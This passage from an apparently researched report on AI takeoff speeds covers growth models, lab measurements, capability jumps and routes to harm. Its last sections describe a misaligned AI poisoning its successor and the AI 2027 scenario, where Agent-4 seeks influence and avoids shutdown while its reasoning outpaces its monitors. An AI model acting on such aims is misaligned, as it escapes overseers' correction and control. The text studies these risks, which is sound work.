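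The other specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the relevant quantity may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that a near-full-size experiment has become *more* expensive relative to the cost of a researcher. The companies didn't respond by shifting towards labour, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

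The two results have opposite implications, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimated elasticities, but any change in it over the decade would. The experiments specification is especially sensitive to such a change, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

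Better extrapolation from small experiments would relieve a shortage of full-size ones, but more efficient software wouldn't, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for training the largest models in the same proportion. GovAI notes that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that more research could improve the methods. If millions of automated researchers worked on these methods, the past elasticity might no longer hold.

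Compute could also become a constraint later, when a laboratory trains the improved model, because some inventions help only at large scale. Tadepalli uses an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 from changes that help at any scale.

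Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 makes AI a hundred times more capable, but raising it further does nothing. The relation L = C · A in the growth equation then no longer holds, because better software stops adding to the supply of research labour. Cunningham and colleagues also give another possible reading of the history, in which researchers may have looked for methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to grow. With fixed compute, they might have found different methods.

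### Training time

Training time affects generation time, the length of one pass through the loop, but does not change L, λ or β. GovAI says the largest training runs can take three months or more. If nothing could shorten them, a laboratory could complete at most four generations a year, however capable its AI.

Laboratories can shorten a training run by accepting a weaker model. Halving the length of a run on the same chips halves its compute. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, better methods make up for the loss in 7.6 months. If research ran ten times as fast, they would do so in about 23 days. Training time therefore limits progress less as software improves faster, at least until the scale problem above gets in the way. Laboratories can also improve one model repeatedly after its main training. GovAI considers it unclear how far either workaround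 can go, and knows of no direct evidence.

### Tasks that only people can do

If people must still do some of the research, research output reaches the ceiling in Tadepalli's model and stops growing in step with L. GovAI notes that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would limit research output. One task that might resist automation is choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill known as research taste.

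Uneven automation can also produce a short burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose training requires two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each process takes 50 units of compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving, because almost all the remaining compute goes to the process that AI can't improve. Progress on one component of A then no longer raises A, even though labour is not in short supply.

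### Data

The growth equation has no term for data. It converts efficiency directly into research labour, so if a more capable model also needs new data, a gain in A adds less to L than the equation implies. GovAI reports that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

Sebastian Benthall argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that self-modification alone wouldn't produce a superintelligence. An agent has to predict its surroundings to achieve its goals, and how well it predicts depends on its data and hardware as well as its reasoning methods. Rewriting its own code changes only the methods, and even a perfect reasoner can't extract more information from a set of observations than they contain. Benthall concluded that policy should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

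The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that today's systems are near the limit. People learn to reason from far less text than AI models train on, so training methods can probably improve a lot. The stock of data can also grow. In mathematics and programming, models now generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. Much of AI research can be learned the same way, because an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result.

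In biology, feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Benthall's objection is therefore stronger against a rapid gain in all abilities than against a rapid gain in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction between *narrow* capabilities, which are enough to keep the software loop going, and *broad* ones, which affect the rest of the economy.

### Limits on efficiency

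Software can't become more efficient forever. If the low-level programs that run a model already use half of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Near such a limit, each improvement takes far more work than the last, so β in the growth equation rises. Returns to software research then fall below 1, and growth slows.

Other parts of the system have improved by many orders of magnitude and may continue to improve. The limit affects a takeoff only if it is close to the starting point, and nobody knows how close it is.

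### Simulated takeoffs

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after AI has automated all of AI research, with compute fixed. The result depends on three uncertain inputs: the immediate speed-up from automation (2-fold to 32-fold), the returns to software research (0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2), and how much further software can improve before it reaches its limits (six to sixteen factors of ten). They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

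A simpler calculation shows how the inputs affect the result. Suppose efficiency doubles every 7.6 months before automation, and automation immediately makes research eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes just under a month. If the returns are 1.2 and researchers never duplicate each other's work, ten doublings take about six months. If the returns are 0.7, they take more than four years, although the first year still brings about three and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the returns are 1.2 but automation only doubles the speed of research, ten doublings take two years. The initial speed-up therefore matters at least as much as whether growth is above the threshold for acceleration, although the threshold gets most of the attention.

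A GovAI calculation leaves out the initial jump. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and uses the average of historical estimates from three fields of AI research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, a λ above 1 is odd because it implies that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way, and the standard model caps λ at 1. With λ set to 1 and the same returns, the calculation gives about 23 months.

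GovAI also warns that the estimates come from years when compute grew quickly. Some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on the additional compute, in which case the true returns are lower than estimated.

The AI Futures Project's model starts before automation is complete. AI coders and chips determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The length of takeoff, which the project estimates at a year and a half, depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves with each advance and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

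In February 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a simplified version with eight parameters by its researcher Thomas Kwa. It predicts that AI will have automated 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. The time from then to far superhuman systems is a separate quantity.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Two economics papers from the autumn of 2026 start from data on current AI and ask whether it improves itself strongly enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. For Cunningham and colleagues, the answer depends on a product of three elasticities:

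return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. From historical data, they estimate the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional index point makes research more than about 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

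Cunningham and colleagues could only roughly estimate the actual effect of each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing.

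The result is sensitive to how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate of threefold a year, but they also list one of tenfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. With growth of 2.5-fold, an estimate for training at the largest scale, the threshold rises to 18 percent, so we can't yet determine from this calculation whether the loop sustains itself.

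Tadepalli reaches a similar view of where the uncertainty lies. He sets two conditions for an explosion, and the one on capability is hard to test because nobody has a full list of research tasks. He instead uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people.

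These figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and left out compute for experiments. He considers the ranking of the two returns more robust, with efficiency the lower in 80 percent of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

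The capability figure is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests, because Tadepalli took the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's test suite. METR chose those tasks to measure AI, and real research may include many more long, ill-defined projects. If it does, each doubling of the horizon would automate less of the remaining work.

The papers don't contradict each other, because a loop can be too weak now and still be on course to become strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since the first coding agents, while Tadepalli works out where past trends lead if AI keeps taking over tasks at the same rate.

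### What has been measured inside the laboratories

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. These tasks resemble a large part of AI research, but unlike deciding what to work on, they have a clear goal and a score.

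Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how far AI has automated the company's model research and development. Tadepalli writes that Anthropic sorted this work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated its level of automation. According to GovAI, the share of the work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

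That is a very fast change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps people with the work they still do. It could be lower if the automated tasks were not the ones holding up progress, or if people spend the time they save checking the results.

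Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to a discussion of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figures, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, the output of useful code can at most double. An eightfold rise means that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code is worth little, and we can't tell which from the number of lines.

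Surveys of staff provide even weaker evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would need converting into a speed of progress, and experts disagree about the conversion rate. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall speed of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of the staff's work would be enough. The estimates differ largely because the two organizations disagree about the bottlenecks described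 above.

A better approach is to measure how fast finished models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

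METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the 80 percent estimate is about right, it fits Redwood's conversion better than Anthropic's, since it is hard to believe that Anthropic's staff have become anything like 40 times as productive.

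A doubling of speed shows that AI already contributes substantially to its own development. It doesn't show that growth would keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, because both were growing. Still, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

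### The sceptics' case

In September 2026, Ramez Naam asked, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" That is a fair question about these figures. Companies have had useful coding agents since early 2025, and their staff report working several times as fast. If research responded so strongly to AI, we would expect progress across the industry to be far ahead of its old trend, but METR estimates that progress for all developers together is only 1.4 times the earlier rate.

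Naam argued in 2014 that self-improvement needn't be explosive. He pointed out that Intel had long used huge numbers of its own chips to design better ones, and the result was steady exponential growth. GovAI replies that people still did most of the design work in such cases, so better chips sped up only a small part of it. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the process that leads to the next one. The chip industry is therefore good evidence against an explosion under partial automation, but weaker evidence about full automation.

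In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against the idea that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and finds the usual arguments for it too weak. He points out that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping Moore's law going, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks and physical limits also hinder sustained growth. Exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

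Research is getting harder, but the growth models already include this as β, and on the estimates above the growth in automated labour roughly offsets it. Linear improvement isn't decisive either, because whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale. On the Epoch index, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. But if every point made research a fixed percentage more productive, a steady rise in points would mean an exponential rise in research output.

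Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The evidence for sustained acceleration is a few noisy estimates near a threshold, and most of them ignore at least one factor that could slow growth. That evidence falls well short of justifying confidence in growth through many orders of magnitude. The worry about safety requires much less growth, however. It would still apply if AI made three years of progress in one year and then stalled, even though Thorstad would be right about the singularity.

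## Can capability jump suddenly, and how would anyone tell?

In the growth equations, AI progress speeds up because AI helps to improve itself. Capability could also jump without this feedback, if one new method or one larger training run raised it far above the trend. People would then have less time to react than the equations suggest.

A sudden jump in capability is different from fast growth. Suppose one AI system doubles in ability every month for ten months, while another stays the same for ten months and then improves a thousandfold overnight. Both end at about the same level, but only the first goes through nine intermediate versions that people can test and learn from.

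*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which maps disagreements about AI risk, treats a discontinuity in capability and a feedback loop that causes an intelligence explosion as separate questions. It defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump in capability, caused by much faster improvement than the previous trend would imply, even if the curve has no literal break. On the project's reading of their published views, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both a jump around human-level AI and an intelligence explosion, Paul Christiano expects an explosion with no jump, and the economist Robin Hanson expects neither. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that growth becomes explosive, but disagree about whether the world economy would first go through complete doublings of about a year each, which would be obvious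 to everyone.

### How a jump could happen without a loop

One proposed cause of a sudden jump is a missing component, since some machines do almost nothing until the last part is in place. The project's example is whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a brain into software. An emulation that is 99 percent complete presumably has far less than 99 percent of the abilities of a working one. If human-level AI is similar, the final step could take a system from not very useful to human-level at once.

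If no single part is decisive, the project looks at how many breakthroughs remain. It assumes they are all about the same size, so the last of three covers a third of the remaining distance and the last of fifty covers 2 percent. "Few" means at most two new paradigms (changes as large as the move to deep learning) and fewer than ten smaller breakthroughs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has named four conceptual breakthroughs still to come, though the project notes that each might take several smaller ones. "Few" also includes zero, the case in which existing methods reach human level with more compute and minor improvements. The model therefore groups this case with the most abrupt paths, although it might be the smoothest because there is no last breakthrough to make.

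Unused hardware could cause a jump *after* AI reaches human level. If the first such system needs only a small fraction of existing chips, its owner could run a huge number of copies, or run them very fast, without building more chips. GovAI puts the number of automated researchers that OpenAI's present chips could run at about 20 million. However, the jump would be in the amount of labour, and a shortage of compute for experiments could keep most of that labour from producing progress. The jump would also be smaller if AI took over research piece by piece, because earlier, partly capable systems would already be using some of the hardware.

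The remaining mechanism is a threshold that many tasks share. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but this didn't affect the record speed for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane could first fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. That plane was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement produced a sudden jump in the record.

Reliability could act as a threshold of this kind for AI. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent of each other. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right completes the job 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent, it completes the job 90 percent of the time. For a job of 500 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from under 1 percent to 61 percent. Jobs of roughly that length therefore become feasible at about the same time, whatever their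 subject. How suddenly this happens depends on how quickly the error rate falls.

Such a jump can sometimes be predicted by tracking the right quantities. Someone who tracked the range of aeroplanes as well as their speed could have predicted the new Atlantic record. A jump that depends on a missing component is much harder to predict, because forecasters would need to know how close researchers are to an idea that nobody has had.

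### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, from ship sizes to superconductors. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the new level arrives. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

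Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile, produced jumps of more than a century's worth of progress that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear-cut jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump, but AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the share among all technologies is presumably lower. Large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of about one in a thousand per trend per year, or 1 percent in a decade. That figure is a poor guide to AI because it is raised by the choice of trends and lowered by the inclusion of centuries in which little happened.

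Jumps of at least ten years were more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7). Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a jump accompanied a change. If AI follows the same pattern, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a pause while the old trend catches up.

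Whether something counts as a jump often depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which was closer to how ship sizes had actually grown. Growth equations with an exponent above 1 also produce hyperbolas, so a new AI model that seems like a large jump to someone who expected exponential growth could be roughly on schedule for someone who expected an intelligence explosion.

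The choice of measure matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. Energy per unit of weight was the measure that mattered for people living in cities, because a single bomber could now carry enough explosive power to destroy one.

Neither of the AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, contained a jump of ten years or more. But a jump of one year could overwhelm a safety team and still fall far below that cut-off. At METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, ten years of progress would be about 33 doublings, or a ten-billion-fold gain. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts put the default chance of any particular large jump quite low, and found the arguments that general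 AI would be an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. That still seems reasonable for jumps of ten years.

### FrontierMath in percentages and in odds

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which once wrote that AI might be unable to solve some of them for decades. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026.

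The gain is 93 percentage points in fourteen months. The odds, meaning the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing, rose by a factor of about 770, from 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 to 0.976 ÷ 0.024, or about 41. The two scales divide up this gain differently, as three scores from the months between show. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports 88 percent for Claude Fable 5.

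| Best score | Odds | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (at launch) | 0.053 | | |
| 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 0.15 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 0.61 | 25 | 4.1 |
| 88% (Claude Fable 5, revised tier) | 7.3 | 50 | 12 |
| 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, revised tier) | 41 | 10 | 5.5 |

In percentage points, the last step looks like progress running out of steam. In odds, it is bigger than either of the first two.

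The test changed between the two scores that make up the largest step on both scales. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, after which all scores rose. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 Epoch scored and that no model could get credit for them. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent, or 18 problems, would then have been 18 of 29 sound problems, or 62 percent. The next step would have multiplied the odds by about 4.5 instead of 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch had also raised the token limit per problem tenfold in November 2025.

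Single problems also affect the factor. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the best early score as 6.3 percent, or 3 of 48 problems, which lowers the factor from 770 to about 600. The later score of 97.6 percent is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch now scores. One more failure there would have lowered the factor from 770 to about 370, and one more success would have made it infinite.

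Even steady progress can look abrupt on a test like this. If the odds grow by 60 percent a month, the average rate over the fourteen months, a score takes about ten months to climb from 0.1 to 10 percent, then nine months to go from 10 to 90 percent. Someone who checks only the percentage will see a long flat stretch followed by a surge, even though the odds grew at a constant rate.

GPT-6 Astra has a much smaller lead on other measures. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The four-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly less than the index has typically gained from one doubling of training compute. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of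 $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, and the other four scored zero.

A change in testing conditions can affect a score as much as a year of progress. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-3 test with the test's standard software, and 99.9 percent when different software connected it to the puzzles. Converted to odds, the two scores differ by a factor of about 600. If the lower score had come from an old model and the higher one from a new model, an observer who saw only the scores would have inferred an enormous jump in capability.

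### Infinities that come from the scale

Infinity can't mean very much on a measure that one more correct answer can make infinite. Ord works out when reaching infinity is meaningful. He calls two measures *similar* if either one growing without limit implies that the other does too, as with capability and its logarithm. People who use different scales can disagree about whether progress is faster than exponential, as they can with chess ratings. But the test for singular growth, which is whether a measure reaches infinity on a given date, gives the same answer on all similar measures because they reach infinity together.

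Percentages and odds are not similar, since percentages stop at 100 and odds have no upper limit. Ord's main example is reliability and the average number of tasks between failures, which are not similar either. Suppose a system fails on 10 percent of tasks, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. It completes an average of 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. After ten months the number is infinite. The curve is an exact hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, so it looks like a textbook intelligence explosion, even though reliability only rose by one percentage point a month until it reached 100 percent.

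For such cases, Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that come from the choice of coordinates and infinities that remain in any coordinates. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained a lasting infinity at the centre and another infinity at the edge, which physicists took decades to establish could be removed by choosing better coordinates.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system can do the kinds of task in the test, at any length, with perfect reliability. The system could still be unable to keep learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity, none of which the test covers. Another system could outdo it even at the tested skills, by solving harder problems or using less compute. Ord adds that the infinite quantity is a duration,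 not a speed, so it gives no particular reason to expect shorter generation times. A forecast that the time horizon "goes to infinity" in some year is therefore a forecast about reliability on one class of tasks, and drawing conclusions about superintelligence from it requires a further argument.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had an earlier argument about scales and jumps in language models. In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger ones have, and gave dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). If dangerous abilities could appear in the same way, tests on small models would give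 no warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly. Under that rule, if a model's chance of getting each token of a ten-token answer right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its chance of getting credit rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth.

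Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The choice of scoring rule also depends on how the answer will be used. A program meant to break into a computer may achieve nothing if only 95 percent of it is correct. The all-or-nothing score may therefore be the relevant one for assessing harm, in which case the jump is real even though the underlying improvement is gradual.

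Later work found that some jumps appear even with smooth scoring rules. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, then began to improve. Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues found that performance can be hard to forecast even when it improves smoothly. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are hard to predict from scale.

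Researchers have also become better at predicting new abilities. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that training small models further on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is useful, but it covers only two doublings of compute. The dispute therefore ended between the original positions. Scoring rules explain many of the sudden jumps, but some remain under a different rule, and forecasters can predict abilities only a limited way ahead.

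### What "sudden" has to mean

To be useful for estimating harm, a definition of a capability jump has to start with a measure connected to the harm. The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump in ship size, but it lost money for years. In a current example from *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's researchers and a co-author found it unclear whether Anthropic's model Mythos was ahead of the trend in *discovering* software vulnerabilities, but they saw a big jump in *exploiting* them. The jump in exploitation matters more directly to someone who defends a network.

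The definition also requires someone to have recorded the trend, including its shape and the test conditions, before the jump. FrontierMath Tier 4 had no earlier trend when it appeared, and Epoch then changed both the problems and the token limit, so nobody can say how many months early the 97.6 percent score came.

Finally, the size of the jump has to be compared with the time people need to respond. Let J be the number of months by which a dangerous level of capability arrives earlier than the trend implied, and let R be the number of months it takes to build a safeguard. Suppose people plan to finish the safeguard just as the trend reaches that level, and speed up their plans as soon as they see a jump. The time without protection is then

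exposure = min(J, R).

Suppose the trend reaches the dangerous level in month 10 and the safeguard takes 6 months, so work is due to start in month 4. If the capability arrives in month 8 instead, work is already under way and finishes in month 10, leaving 2 months of exposure. If it arrives today, work starts today and the exposure is 6 months. A jump of ten years would also leave 6 months, provided the same safeguard still worked. Jumps much shorter than the response time, R, do little damage, and for jumps longer than R, the exposure equals R. If people take D months to notice the jump, R becomes R + D.

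The formula assumes that work on a safeguard can begin before the dangerous capability exists. For some faults it can't, because researchers can study the fault only in a system that has it. The exposure is then at least R even if capability arrives exactly on trend, and smooth growth gives no more protection than a jump.

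## How would fast capability gain lead to harm?

A gap in protection leads to harm only if something else happens while it lasts. Writers on AI risk mostly consider four possibilities: a misaligned AI system escapes control, someone misuses a new destructive ability, a small group seizes power, or one state attacks another for fear of falling behind. All four could happen even if AI improved slowly, but each includes a step that rapid improvement makes easier.

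### What speed adds

Whether protection keeps up with fast progress depends on the field. In largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, GovAI thinks attack and defence could speed up together, although slow decisions inside organisations may still hold defenders back. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer a vaccine. Institutions also add delays that a better vaccine wouldn't shorten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine. It took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

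Faster progress also widens the gap between the model a laboratory has tested and the one it is about to use. Suppose thorough testing takes three months, and the next model is ready by the end of it. At the ordinary pace, the new model is three months of progress ahead of the tested one. At ten times that pace, it is ahead by what would ordinarily be two and a half years of progress, and the test results are a much poorer guide to it. Supervision becomes less reliable for the same reason if the laboratory uses older, trusted models to monitor newer ones.

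A fast schedule can be safe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that existing restrictions may already cover whatever a new model can do, and that a developer can hold the model back until better controls are ready. The danger arises when the developer must release the model before then, or believes it must.

A misaligned system may also influence its successors. When AI writes the code, prepares the training data and runs the tests for the next model, a fault in one generation can pass to the next. This could happen by accident, or the system could "poison" its successor, as GovAI puts it. The problem comes from automation rather than speed, but automation also makes the research fast. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill to spot its faults.

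Fast capability gain would also turn a small lead over rivals into a large one. GovAI cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. If progress were ten times faster than usual and open models still trailed by four months, the closed models would be ahead by more than three years of ordinary progress. Their developers would still need time to turn better AI into money, weapons or influence.

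### Loss of control in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known detailed story of a takeoff that ends in loss of control. The leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI, but their median dates were later.

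OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next:

| Date in the scenario | Best model | Algorithmic progress compared with people working alone | Role of OpenBrain's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Work with AI assistants |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Manage teams of AI agents |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Decide what is worth studying |
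| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times | Most can't usefully contribute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Barely follow the work |

In the *AI 2027* scenario, algorithms are improving twice as fast by the end of 2026. That is close to the speed-up METR found at Anthropic in October, but the scenario's figure covers only algorithms, which *AI 2027* takes to be about half of AI progress.

OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and the training process can't distinguish honest statements from ones that only look honest, except within a narrow range of checkable claims. As a result, Agent-4 develops its own aims, which are roughly to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. This fault doesn't depend on speed, because the same training would produce it even if it took ten years.

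Meanwhile, the overseers fall behind. As early as April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. It works through problems in long strings of numbers rather than English, so nobody can simply read its reasoning. OpenBrain then uses Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4, whose internal language is as hard for Agent-3 to understand as Agent-3's is for people.

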